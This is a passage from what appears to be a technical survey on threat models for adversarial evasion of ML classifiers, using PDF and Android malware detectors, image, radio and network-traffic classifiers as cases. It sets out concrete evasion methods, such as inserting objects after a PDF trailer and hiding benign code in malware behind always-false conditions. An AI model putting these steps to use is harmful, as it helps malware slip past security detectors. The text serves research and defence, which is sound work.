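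Smutz and Stavrou had published descriptions of only 135 of PDFrate's features. Šrndić and Laskov wrote their own code to compute those 135. To get the details right, they compared its results with what PDFrate reported about a set of test files, so their ability to compute the features depended partly on access to the service.

| PDFrate's features | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Known, and the attacker can raise or lower them | 35 | Capital letters in the author's name, creation date |
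| Known, but the attacker can only raise them | 33 | Number of fonts, number of pages, file size |
| Known, but the attacker cannot set them directly | 67 | Positions of keywords, total length of the author's name |
| Undisclosed | 67 | |

The attacker therefore knew two-thirds of the features and could change one-third. These limits partly reflect the tool that Šrndić and Laskov used, which could insert content but not delete it. They could raise but not lower 33 of the features, including the number of JavaScript keywords. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, attacked a copy of PDFrate with a tool that could also delete parts of a file, and the JavaScript count fell in 10,728 of their 16,985 successful variants. The malicious code still ran because the PDF reader doesn't need the keyword. A specification should include how the attacker edits files as well as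 which features she can change.

### From a feature vector back to a file

Attacks on feature vectors produce a list of numbers, but the attacker has to submit a file. A feature mapping φ turns a file z into a feature vector φ(z). The attacker has to find a file that maps to the vector she wants, and such a file may not exist. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls this the *inverse feature-mapping problem*.

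Šrndić and Laskov built their files by exploiting a difference between PDFrate and PDF readers. A PDF ends with a trailer, which points to a table of where each object is in the file. A reader starts at the trailer and jumps to the table, so it skips anything between the two. PDFrate scans the whole file. If the attacker inserts the text "obj obj" in the gap, PDFrate counts two more objects, but the reader displays the same document. If the attacker inserts a second author field with a three-letter name, PDFrate will usually record the author's name as three letters long even if the original had ten, because it tends to use the last author field it finds. These insertions are trivial to detect for anyone who looks for them, but they don't interfere with the malicious code.

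Even with this freedom, the files did not come out as planned. Šrndić and Laskov give the values for one file:

| Feature | Original file | Value the attack wanted | Value in the new file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonts | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| Length of the author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| JavaScript keywords | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| File size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
| Relative position of the first "AcroForm" keyword | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.007 |

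The attack called for an author's name with two lowercase letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters, but a total length of zero. No name can meet both requirements, so the new name had 11 characters. The file size could not be negative. The "AcroForm" keyword stayed about 192 bytes from the start of the file, but the file became almost ten times as long, so the keyword's relative position fell to about a tenth of its old value. The attacker therefore changed this feature without directly controlling it.

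Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes *side-effect features*. If x is the original vector and δ the change the attacker wants, the new file has the features

φ(z′) = x + δ + η,

where η is the side effect. An attacker who adds a function call to an Android app, for example, may also have to add its parameters and the code it depends on, and each addition may be a feature. Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can raise or lower the score. If δ was the best change available under the feature limits, the side effects can't improve on it, but a smaller change might benefit.

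An altered file must also meet conditions that a feature vector does not express. Pierazzi and colleagues ask attack designers to state which edits are available, which behavior the file must keep, whether it must look genuine to a person, and which automatic cleaning it must survive. For example, adding unused permissions to an Android app changes its features without affecting what it does, but a defender can detect and remove them.

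They also prove that a file can evade the classifier only if some permitted feature vector evades it, and that the reverse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted change exactly, as she can with the pixels of an image. A test on feature vectors can therefore rule out attacks on files, provided its limits allow for the side effects of editing a file. A test that kept the position of PDFrate's "AcroForm" keyword fixed would exclude the file in the table.

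A test on feature vectors can also greatly overstate the danger. Smutz and Stavrou tested PDFrate by directly replacing the values of its six most important features with random values typical of benign files, and detection became much worse. Šrndić and Laskov repeated this with ten features and got a similar result. When they built actual PDFs, changing one or two features had some effect, but the full attack failed because they could change only five of the ten features and the unplanned changes accumulated.

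The inverse problem did not protect Drebin, the Android malware detector from the first section. Pierazzi and colleagues gave their attacker perfect knowledge of it and proceeded as follows:

1. They took the 500 features that most strongly indicate a benign app.
2. For each feature, they cut up to five pieces of code containing it out of real benign apps, together with whatever that code needs to work.
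3. They inserted each piece into a nearly empty app and recorded all the features it brought along, so that they could estimate the side effects in advance.
4. They ranked the pieces by how much each would lower the score of a particular malicious app, counting only features that the app did not already have, and chose enough of them to make it look benign.
5. They inserted the chosen pieces behind a condition that is always false, written so that automatic analysis has trouble recognizing this. The added code never runs, and the malware behaves as before.

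The attack evaded Drebin, and a hardened version of it, with every app that the editing software could process without an error. The attack did not have to solve the inverse problem exactly, because the classifier only had to misclassify the final file.

Attacks on network traffic detectors have the same difficulty. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) points out that researchers who publish such attacks do not check whether the altered packets can still do harm. A success rate measured without that check may count packets that are useless to an attacker.

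### Eight scenarios and four tests

Šrndić and Laskov defined eight scenarios by rating the attacker's knowledge of the features (F), the training data (T) and the classifier (C) each as high or low. Each scenario is named after the components she knows well, so an attacker in FT knows the features and the training data well but not the classifier. In scenario O, her knowledge of all three is low. Knowledge counts as high if it gives her a substantial advantage, even if it is incomplete.

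They tested only the four scenarios in which the attacker knows the features (F). An attacker without that knowledge would have to deduce the features from PDFrate's output or measure how changes to the file itself affect its score, and they knew of no technique for either.

| Scenario | Knowledge vector | Attacker's surrogate | Attacker's data | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Support vector machine | Surrogate | Mimicry, gradient |
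| FC | (D̂, X̂, f, ŵ) | Random forest | Surrogate | Mimicry |
| FT | (D, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Support vector machine | Contagio | Mimicry, gradient |
| FTC | (D, X̂, f, ŵ) | Random forest | Contagio | Mimicry |

In Biggio and Roli's notation, X has a hat in every row because the attacker knew only 135 of the 202 features. Scenario F therefore has the same vector as their zero-knowledge attacker, although the attacker in scenario F could compute two-thirds of the target's features exactly. A specification should give the numbers instead of the hat: "The attacker can compute 135 of the 202 features. By inserting text before the trailer, she can set 35 of them and raise another 33."

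PDFrate's training set was 10,000 PDFs from Contagio, half benign and half malicious. Contagio is the public collection that also supplied the malicious files for the 2013 experiment. Šrndić and Laskov obtained all but one of the 10,000 PDFs. Their Surrogate dataset had the same size and composition, but its malicious files were March 2012 uploads to VirusTotal, a virus-scanning service, and its benign files came from Google searches. They removed four files from Surrogate that also appeared in Contagio.

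The attacks started with 100 malicious files from Contagio. PDFrate had been trained on these files, which should have made them harder to disguise. The attacker prepared each file offline and submitted only the finished version to PDFrate.

### How the two attacks worked

The *mimicry attack* makes a malicious file resemble a benign one. The attacker picks a benign file and copies its values for all the features she can change, within the limits of her tool. She does this with 30 benign files, scores the results on her surrogate and submits the one with the lowest score. The attack works with any surrogate because it needs no gradient.

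The *gradient attack* is the 2013 attack from the previous section, including the density term that draws the file toward benign samples. It needs a surrogate with a gradient, so Šrndić and Laskov ran it only in F and FT, where the surrogate was a support vector machine. Both attacks computed a complete feature vector before building the file, because converting each change into a file before making the next one would have let the side effects build up.

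### What the attacker gained from more knowledge

Before the attacks, PDFrate gave 97 of the 100 files a score of 100%. Afterward, the median scores were 28% to 42% for mimicry and 29% to 34% for the gradient attack, depending on the scenario. In every case except mimicry in scenario F, at least three-quarters of the files scored below 50%.

In F, where the attacker knew only the features, the median was 42% with mimicry and 34% with the gradient attack. In FTC, where the attacker had full knowledge, mimicry brought it down to 28%, only 6 points below the best result in F. A tester who had run only mimicry would have measured a difference of 14 points, more than twice as large, because mimicry was a poor method for the attacker in F.

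The other differences are also small. Knowing the algorithm but not the data (FC) lowered mimicry to 37%, 5 points better than F. Adding the training data lowered it another 9 points, to 28%, and improved the gradient attack by 5 points. Each of these medians comes from only 100 files and one target, so differences of a few points don't establish a firm order.

The success of the gradient attack in F is surprising, because its surrogate was poor. The support vector machine trained on the Surrogate dataset classified only 61% of the Contagio files correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It misclassified more than a quarter of the attack files as benign before the attacker had changed anything. The pull toward benign samples probably explains much of the attack's success, since it doesn't depend on the surrogate's decision boundary. Šrndić and Laskov did not test the attack without this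 pull.

The attacker's data had a larger effect on the score she expected. In FC, her random forest gave her finished files a median score of 18%, but PDFrate gave the same files 37%. In FTC, her forest gave 29% and PDFrate 28%. The substitute training data is the likelier cause of the gap in FC. Picking the best of 30 candidates on the surrogate could also make a local estimate too optimistic, but she did the same in FTC, where the estimate was accurate even though her forest used only 135 of PDFrate's 202 features. For an attacker who can submit only once, a reliable local estimate may matter more than improving the score by a few points, because she can use it to decide which files are ready to send.

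Whether these scores count as evasion depends on the threshold, and PDFrate's designers did not set one. According to Xu and colleagues, the usual threshold is 50%, but the designers said that any value from 20% to 80% made little difference, because most ordinary files score close to 0% or 100%. Every median in the study was at least 28%, so at a threshold of 20%, PDFrate would have caught at least half of the altered files in each test. Šrndić and Laskov checked all possible thresholds and found that detection fell sharply when the defender allowed false alarms on fewer than 0.5% of benign files.

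A score near 30% also means that the trees disagree. *When a Tree Falls* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2016) later proposed treating such disagreement as a sign that the forest's classification is unreliable. An attacker who knew about that rule would have to aim for a much lower score.

### Whether hidden features would have stopped the attack

Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowledge of the features was the main factor in PDFrate's insecurity, and that designers who rely on hand-picked features have to hide a critical mass of them. Their experiment can't support that ranking because every attacker had the same 135 features. It shows how much the data and the algorithm add once an attacker has those features, but not how she would do without them. They could have tested this by repeating scenario F with 100, 50 and then 10 known features. In the previous section's wine experiment, the best features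 did matter more than the data, but the target was a small regression model.

Later attacks on PDFrate needed much less knowledge of its features. Xu and colleagues assumed only that the attacker knows roughly what kind of feature a detector uses, here features of a PDF's structure. Their program deletes, inserts or replaces random objects in a malicious PDF, taking replacements from three benign files. It runs each variant in an isolated test machine to check that the variant is still malicious, gets the detector's score, and continues from the most promising variants. Without computing any features, the program found evasive versions of all 500 malicious files in the test, both for a copy of PDFrate built on the 135 known features and for Hidost, the 2013 PDF detector that had seemed very robust to its designers.

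For one file, inserting a few benign page objects lowered PDFrate's score from 99.8% to 43%. The edit changed 25 features, and the largest effect came from the number of fonts, which rose from 0 to 70. Exploits don't need text, so most malicious files in the training data contained no fonts, and PDFrate had learned to associate a lack of fonts with malicious files. An attacker could exploit this without knowing that PDFrate counts fonts.

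Xu and colleagues also tested each detector on the variants made for the other. Hidost checks a PDF's tree of objects for 6,087 particular paths, such as the one from the root to the list of pages.

| Variants made to evade | Tested on | Files with a successful variant |
|---|---|---|
| Hidost | PDFrate | 388 of 500 |
| PDFrate | Hidost | 2 of 500 |

To evade Hidost, the attacker has to change the tree, which also changes the counts and positions that PDFrate measures. The changes that evade PDFrate, however, mostly leave Hidost's paths unchanged. An attacker who studies the wrong feature set may therefore succeed or fail, depending on whether the changes also alter the features the target detector uses. Knowing that two detectors use different features is not enough to predict whether an attack will transfer.

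*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) studies an attacker who lacks even rough knowledge of the features and knows nothing about the algorithm or training data. She edits files with a tool that makes random changes, and sees only whether the detector accepts or rejects each one. The attack still evaded both PDFrate and Hidost for all 500 files.

These attackers nearly fit scenario O, but they made up for their missing knowledge with repeated queries, while the 2014 attackers submitted only finished files. Hiding the features is therefore weak protection for a detector that anyone can query. It is still unknown how well an attacker who doesn't know the features and can't make queries would do against PDFrate.

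### Unknown preprocessing in image classifiers

These problems can also arise with image classifiers, whose features are pixels. The attacker can read and change every pixel of the image she submits, but the model usually receives a different image. The system may first crop hers to a square, shrink it to a standard size or compress it. An attacker who doesn't know about these steps will overestimate how much she knows about the features.

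Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much this ignorance weakens an attack. They attacked a standard ImageNet classifier with methods that use only the labels it returns for submitted images. The table gives results for one of these methods, HopSkipJump, as the average straight-line distance between the original and altered images. A smaller distance means a better attack.

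| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels, blending neighbors | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

In the worst case, an unaware attacker needed a change about seven times as large as against the model alone. Geometry explains much of this increase. If she spreads her change evenly over the image and only a fraction p of the pixels reaches the model, the part that reaches it has √p times the length of the whole change. She therefore needs a change 1/√p times as large. For the crop, 1/√p is 256/224, or 1.14, and the measured ratio is 4.2/3.6, or 1.17. For shrinking by keeping single pixels, the formula gives 1,024/224, or 4.6, which matches the experiment. Blending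 requires an even larger change, probably because some of her changes to neighboring pixels cancel out.

She also wastes queries, because many of her images reach the model as identical inputs and return no new information. In the tests that Sitawarin and colleagues plotted, the distance leveled off after about 10,000 queries, and the unaware attacks never caught up with the aware ones.

An attacker who knows how the system shrinks images can avoid the waste. She shrinks her image herself, attacks the small version, and then looks for the smallest change to the full-size image that will shrink to the result. If the shrinking is a matrix M, the answer is

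x′ = x + M⁺(a − Mx),

where x is the full-size image, a is the successful small image and M⁺ is the pseudoinverse of M, which gives the smallest change with the required effect. She can't bypass JPEG compression this way, so Sitawarin and colleagues instead steer the search toward changes that survive compression. With this method, the attacker needed a *smaller* change than against the model with no compression at all. A tester who used only the unaware attack would have concluded that compression made the classifier harder to fool.

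The attacker can also work out the preprocessing. She first uses about 40 queries to find two images that differ by one brightness level in a single pixel but get different labels. Almost any further change is likely to give them the same label. She then guesses a preprocessing step, such as shrinking to 224 pixels, and alters both images in ways that this step would erase. If her guess is right, the model receives the same input as before, so neither label changes. Otherwise, at least one label will probably change.

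Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on public models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, with ten randomly chosen models in each experiment. Identifying the resizing took about 49 queries on average when the attacker considered only common settings, and 632 when she considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels. Identifying crops took about 52 queries, and JPEG settings about 70. She has to make these queries only once per system, but the method can find only steps on her list of guesses.

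In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) attacked the scaling step and the model together, and found that most defenses against scaling attacks fail when the attacker also exploits the model. Sitawarin and colleagues extended the approach to other kinds of preprocessing. In most earlier tests of label-only attacks, researchers had submitted images directly to the model, which in effect gave the attacker full knowledge of the preprocessing and a way around it.

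## Setting whether the attacker knows the learning algorithm and its parameters

An attacker who has data and can turn it into features still has to choose what kind of model to train. In the knowledge vector, f and w represent what she knows about the target's model. Papers often say only that she "knows the model," which can mean any of four things.

| What she knows | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
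| Kind of algorithm | The target is a recurrent neural network | She can pick a surrogate of the same kind and an attack that suits it |
| Exact architecture | Two layers of 32 units | She can build a network with the same structure |
| Training recipe | Loss function, optimizer, hyperparameters | She can train that network in the same way |
| Trained weights | The numbers that training produced | She can compute the target's score and gradient for any input |

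Biggio and Roli's notation splits the training setup between two letters, with the objective function in f and the hyperparameters in w. It also uses a single letter for both the kind of algorithm and the architecture. A specification should therefore state in words which of these the attacker knows.

An attacker who knows one level does not always know the levels above it. The attacker needs the architecture to use the weights, because it determines how to combine them. But someone who downloads a public model usually gets both and may never learn how the model was trained.

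### Why the weights are enough

Consider a small neural network with the score

g(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x + cⱼ).

Each hidden unit j multiplies the features by weights wⱼ, sums them, adds a constant cⱼ, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network then multiplies each unit's output by a weight vⱼ and sums the results. At any input, the gradient is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the units whose output is positive.

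Everything in that sum comes from the architecture and the weights. An attacker who knows both can compute the gradient without the training data or the training recipe, which affect it only through the weights. If her attack needs a loss function, she can choose her own.

An attacker who trains a copy with the same data, architecture and recipe will usually get different weights, because training involves chance. Her copy may still have the same gradient as the original. For instance, swapping two hidden units changes the list of weights but not the score. Her copy's usefulness depends on its gradient, so a tester would learn little by comparing the two lists of weights.

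### How an attack crosses from one learner to another

In the example with two features, the surrogate (1, 1) achieved 89% of the best possible drop because its gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the target's. In the transfer paper, Demontis and colleagues use the same cosine to measure *gradient alignment* between any two models that have gradients:

R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖ ‖∇ℓ‖),

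where ℓ̂ is the surrogate's loss and ℓ the target's, both at the same unaltered input. They average R over many inputs.

Alignment determines only what fraction of the maximum damage the attack does. That maximum depends on the size of the target's gradient, ‖∇ℓ‖, which the attacker can't change by choosing a better surrogate.

Demontis and colleagues tested gradient alignment on images of handwritten 8s and 9s, using six kinds of learner: linear and nonlinear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, neural networks and random forests. They trained a simple and a complex version of each, mostly by changing the strength of *regularization*, a penalty that keeps a model smooth. When the gradients of two models were better aligned, an attack built on one looked more like an attack built directly on the other, and it came closer to doing the same damage. A tester can compute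 alignment quickly without running an attack, but an attacker needs the target's weights to compute it.

On average, the simple version of each learner was the better surrogate. The loss of a complex model has many small dips and bumps, and an attack can stop at one that other models don't share. Simple surrogates remained effective when the attacker trained them on only a fifth of her images. Demontis and colleagues therefore advise using a strongly regularized surrogate for evasion, without first trying to find out how strongly the target was regularized. On this evidence, knowing the target's regularization strength helps the attacker little.

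Attacks also transferred to random forests, which have no gradient. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack limited by straight-line distance changes almost every pixel slightly, so it is likely to change the result of at least one such test on every path through a tree. On Drebin, the Android malware detector, the attacker could add at most 30 features, and the forests were much more robust because so few changes rarely affected every tree. How well an attack transfers therefore depends on the permitted changes as well as on the two learners.

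These models were tiny by current standards, and the cosine rule doesn't predict how well aligned two large networks will be.

### Perfect and limited knowledge of Drebin

The Drebin experiments of 2017 show how much knowing the algorithm helped an attacker against a linear classifier. Demontis and colleagues drew 60,000 apps at random, trained the target classifier on half of them and gave the other half to the attacker, repeating this ten times. All the attackers knew the features but obtained the weights in different ways.

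| Attacker | Source of the weights |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | The target itself |
| Limited knowledge | A support vector machine trained on her own 30,000 apps |
| Mimicry | For each feature, the share of her malware that has it minus the share of her benign apps that have it |

Each attacker ranked the features by the size of their weights and, starting with the largest, added features that lowered the score. In one version of the test, the attacker also removed features that raised the score.

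An attacker with perfect knowledge cut Drebin's detection rate to 60% by changing only two features, at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign apps. Mimicry was less effective than the attacks with perfect or limited knowledge. The mimicry attacker had the same data as the limited-knowledge attacker and lacked only the algorithm, so knowing the algorithm helped. This is probably because mimicry scores each feature separately. If two features nearly always occur together, a support vector machine divides the weight between them, while mimicry counts each in full and overestimates the importance of both.

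Demontis and colleagues also built a hardened version, Sec-SVM, which limits the size of every weight. The attacker with perfect knowledge then had to change fifteen features to reduce detection to 60%. In the ordinary classifier, changing the most influential feature moved the score by about 2.5, compared with 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Even so, they considered Sec-SVM's performance unsatisfying against attackers with either perfect or limited knowledge.

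The hardened version also makes exact weights less useful to the attacker. If every weight had the same size, changing any feature in the right direction would help her equally, so she would need to know only the signs of the weights. The gap between attacks with perfect and limited knowledge should therefore be smaller when the target's weights are more even.

### Radio fingerprints: the model without the data

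In the Drebin experiments, the attacker with limited knowledge had neither the weights nor the target's data. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated knowledge of the model from knowledge of the data in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*. They attacked classifiers that identify wireless devices by the signal distortions their small hardware flaws cause. They trained a convolutional network and two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, to tell ten devices apart, with 36,000 packets from each device.

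The attacker adds one fixed pattern, a *universal perturbation*, to every signal. Her success rate levels off at 90%, because a strong pattern makes every packet look as if it came from one particular device, and a tenth of the packets did come from that device.

Ma and colleagues define two attackers with partial knowledge. "GB1" knows the model but lacks the target's data, so she records her own from the same ten devices. "GB2" has the target's data but not its architecture, so her surrogate has two fewer convolutional layers or a recurrent layer half as wide. GB1 did nearly as well as the white-box attacker, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the similarity of the two datasets and to how well the models generalize. They do not say the same of GB2. But an attacker who lacked both the data and the architecture still succeeded 88.2% of the time against the LSTM, using a pattern with a thousandth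 of the signal's power.

The definition of GB1 shows how papers merge the four levels. "The model's information is revealed" could mean the architecture or the trained weights. Ma and colleagues attribute the result to similar decision boundaries in the surrogate and the target, which implies that the attacker trained her own copy. Her vector is then (D̂, X, f, ŵ). If she had the weights, it would be (D̂, X, f, w), and a result close to white-box would be unsurprising.

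The comparison probably understates how much knowing the weights helps, because the white-box attacker also had to use a universal perturbation. PGD, a standard method that computes a separate change for each input, succeeded almost every time against the LSTM and the GRU, while a universal perturbation of the same strength succeeded about 80% and 60% of the time, respectively. Ma and colleagues left PGD out of the tests with partial knowledge because the attacker would need each packet in advance, which is a limit on her access to the input rather than on her knowledge of the model.

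They also tried surrogates of other kinds:

| Surrogate | Success against the convolutional network | Success against the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 90% | 90% |
| Smaller convolutional network | 52.3% | 86.1% |
| Smaller LSTM | 78.5% | 90% |
| Smaller GRU | 86.8% | 90.1% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better between similar architectures. The LSTM results fit this conclusion, although they are too close to the 90% ceiling to show much difference. The results for the convolutional network don't fit it, because the smaller convolutional network was the worst of the five surrogates tried against that target. Knowing the kind of algorithm would therefore have led this attacker to choose the wrong surrogate.

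### Car networks: the same architecture on different data

*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) found much less benefit from a shared architecture. The target detectors learn to predict or reconstruct normal messages on a car's internal network and raise an alarm when a message differs too much from their output. The researchers split the recorded data in two, trained six architectures on each part and tested each one as a surrogate against all six.

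The table shows results for one target, a short LSTM with two recurrent layers, on traffic from a real car with simulated attacks. The alternative surrogate is a longer LSTM with four recurrent layers. Each figure is the percentage-point fall in the detection rate for the gradient method that worked best when the attacker had full knowledge.

| What the attacker has | Random values | Signal shifted gradually to a random value | Signal shifted gradually to zero | Extra replayed messages |
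|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 59.9 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 45.1 |
| Its training data, longer LSTM | 21.2 | 26.8 | 20.0 | 25.1 |
| Its architecture, separate data | 21.2 | 13.2 | 35.1 | 19.8 |
| Separate data, longer LSTM | 24.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 18.0 |

The last two rows show how much knowing the architecture helps when the data differ. In three of the four columns, this knowledge changed the result by less than 4 points, and in two of those the attacker did slightly better with the wrong architecture. Having the training data helped more in two columns, but neither kind of knowledge helped nearly as much as having the target itself.

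The exception is the third column, where a copy trained on separate data did as well as the target. That column needs caution because the detection rates before and after the attack may come from different sets of messages. In the tests where the attacker had the training data, some changes were so small that they round to zero, yet detection rose by up to 17 points.

The experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of having the exact weights. Longari and colleagues' attacks stop as soon as the surrogate's score falls below its alarm threshold. That is enough when the surrogate is the target itself, but when it is a separately trained copy, a small difference in score or threshold can still trigger the target's alarm. Demontis and colleagues recommend that the attacker push the input as far past the boundary as her limit allows, because such attacks transfer better. Longari and colleagues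 could test this explanation by letting the attack continue past that point.

The stopping rule may also explain part of the disagreement with the radio experiment, where a copy trained on separate data did almost as well as the target. The targets also differ, since the radio networks learned to separate ten labeled devices, while the car detectors learned only what normal traffic looks like. Their training did not determine how they should score an attack, so two car detectors can agree on normal messages and still respond differently to abnormal ones.

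The two papers also use the same terms for different attackers. In the car paper, a "grey-box" attacker has the data but not the architecture, (D, X, f̂, ŵ). The radio paper calls this attacker GB2, and Muñoz-González and colleagues call it LK-SL. An attacker with the exact architecture but separate data is "grey-box" in the radio paper but falls under "black-box" in the car paper. Comparing the two papers' grey-box results would therefore mean comparing attackers who lack different things.

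### Traffic classifiers: an attack learned in advance

An attacker can also use her surrogates before she has an input to disguise. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026), in *NetGuise*, study a censor that blocks connections by classifying the sizes, directions and timing of up to the first 30 packets in each. The attacker wants blocked traffic to pass for one particular allowed application. She can make packets larger or delay them, but can't shrink them or send them early.

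The attacker trains a neural network against local surrogate classifiers to choose the padding and delays that disguise her connections. The trained network disguises new connections without computing gradients or sending queries, and she can use it against classifiers it has never encountered. She therefore has less need for the exact weights of the censor's classifier during the attack, but its success still depends on how closely that classifier resembles her surrogates.

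| What the attacker can see of her own traffic | Mean success, VANT dataset | Mean success, UTMobileNet dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The whole opening sequence | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Only the packets so far | 33.2% | 5.6% |

The attacker knows the same things about the classifier in both rows, but in the first she can see the whole packet sequence of her own connection. Wu and colleagues treat that row as an upper bound, since a live attacker has to commit to each packet before the next one arrives. She succeeded 48% of the time in a test where she could again see the whole sequence but had no traffic from the censor's network environment. A specification that listed only how much she knows about the model would miss the largest of these differences.

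An attack of this kind also needs two success rates. Testing it on the surrogate model used to train it shows how well it works with perfect knowledge, because the training used that model's gradients. Testing it on a model with the same architecture but trained on separate data shows how well it works when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Reporting the first rate as the second would hide any drop in success when the attack is transferred to another model.

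### Targets fine-tuned from public models

Many developers download a public network and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on their own task. An attacker who knows which public model they started from may have most of the target's weights. Neither w nor ŵ describes this case well, since she knows some weights exactly and has to estimate the rest.

Suppose that the public network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, h(x), and the developer leaves it unchanged and trains only a new final layer with weights v and a constant c. The target's score is

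g(x) = v · h(x) + c.

The attacker has h exactly and lacks only 2,049 numbers, which she can estimate by training a final layer on a modest set of her own images. She can even attack without estimating them. She picks an image t that the target surely classifies as benign and changes her own image x until the public network gives it nearly the same 2,048 numbers. The difference between the two scores can't exceed

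‖v‖ · ‖h(x′) − h(t)‖,

where x′ is her altered image. If the two sets of numbers match exactly, the target must give both images the same score, whatever its final layer is. Her limit on changes may keep her from getting that close.

To record this attacker, split w into the public part w₀ and the new part v:

θ = (D̂, X, f, (w₀, v̂)).

The specification should also cover the two sets of training data separately, because the public network's training images may be available even if the developer's are private. It could read, "The attacker has the weights of the public network and knows that the developer retrained only the final layer. She does not have the developer's images or the final layer's weights."

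If the developer retrained every layer, all of the target's weights may differ from the public ones. They equal w₀ + Δ, where w₀ is the public weights and Δ is the change from fine-tuning. The attacker's entry is w₀ + Δ̂, where Δ̂ is her estimate of Δ. She can set Δ̂ to zero and attack the public model directly, or obtain Δ̂ by fine-tuning her own copy. A tester should say which option the attacker used, because the two surrogates may have quite different gradients.

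How much w₀ helps the attacker in that case depends on how far fine-tuning changed the gradient, which the share of weights she started with doesn't measure. In the deepfake experiments of Mamede and colleagues, sharing the pretraining raised the attacker's success by 9 to 21 points, so a common starting point can help even after both sides have trained further. Gmail's file-type detector is at the other extreme, since Δ was zero and the public weights were the target's own.

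## Setting whether the attacker can query the model, and attacks without any access

The data, features, algorithm and parameters in a specification describe what the attacker knows before she starts. Query access lets her learn more, for example by using the model's answers to correct a surrogate. Since θ has no letter for this feedback, a specification has to state in words what each answer contains, how many answers she gets, and when she gets them.

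### What labels and scores reveal

| Feedback | What the target returns | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Rely on a surrogate or on general knowledge |
| Label ("hard-label") | The predicted class | Find points on the boundary between classes |
| Scores ("soft-label") | A probability for every class | Estimate the gradient |

*Contract And Conquer* (2026) defines "hard-label" and "soft-label" this way. Some services fall between the two. Google's image-recognition service, for example, gave scores only for the top few classes (Huan, Wang and colleagues, *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*, 2020).

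The two-feature classifier from the first section has the score 3a + b − 4. The attacker knows that it is linear but doesn't know its weights. If the target returns scores, she can send (2, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 2) and get 3, 6 and 4. Raising a by 1 added 3 and raising b by 1 added 1, so the weights are 3 and 1. The constant must then be −4, so three queries give her perfect knowledge of the parameters.

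If the target returns only labels, all three answers are "malicious" and she learns almost nothing, so she has to search for the point where the label changes. With b fixed at 1, she tries values of a between 0 and 2, halving the interval each time, and after eight queries she knows that the label changes at about a = 1. With b fixed at 0, it changes at about a = 1.33. Raising a by a third offsets lowering b by 1, so a must have three times the weight of b. She has used fewer than 20 queries and knows the best direction to move in. She can't learn the size of the weights, because a score of 6a + 2b − 8 would produce the same labels.

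Against a neural network, the attacker has to estimate the gradient again after each step. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so estimating a single gradient by testing them one at a time would take at least that many queries. Practical attacks change many pixels at once in random directions, which gives a rougher estimate but takes fewer queries.

### How many queries, and when the answers arrive

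*GuidedRay* (2026), an attack on image classifiers, specifies query access precisely. The target returns only its top label, and the attacker has to make it return a particular wrong class within Q queries. The attacker starts with at least one image that the target already assigns to that class. A tester who copies this specification should say whether the queries used to confirm that starting image count toward Q.

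A query limit is hard to interpret unless the rest of the attacker's knowledge is also specified. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes several attacks that use surrogates or models trained in advance to save queries. The Square Attack also needed far fewer queries when Suya and colleagues gave it surrogates.

The choice of queries also matters. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, used a target's labels to train better surrogates. They first blended pairs of images in random proportions and had the target label 100,000 blends per class, which improved the attack by about 3.5%. They then searched for blends close to the target's decision boundary, and 10,000 of these per class improved it by 5.1%. Each search took about six steps, so if each step requires a query,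 the second method used fewer queries than the first, but not ten times fewer.

The number of queries also matters to defenders, who can charge for queries, cap them, or use a *stateful* detector, which records past queries and looks for suspiciously similar ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) is one attempt to improve such detectors.

A classifier's answer can help the current attack only if the attacker sees it in time. A spammer who learns the next day which messages got through can use that only to improve later batches. A specification should therefore include whether the attacker sees each answer before choosing her next input.

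Testers also have to keep their own queries separate from the attacker's, because measuring an attack's success requires submitting the result to the target. *ARMOR++* (2026), an attack on deepfake detectors, runs the target once, after choosing the final image, and uses the output only for reporting. It doesn't use the target to choose the attack's settings either.

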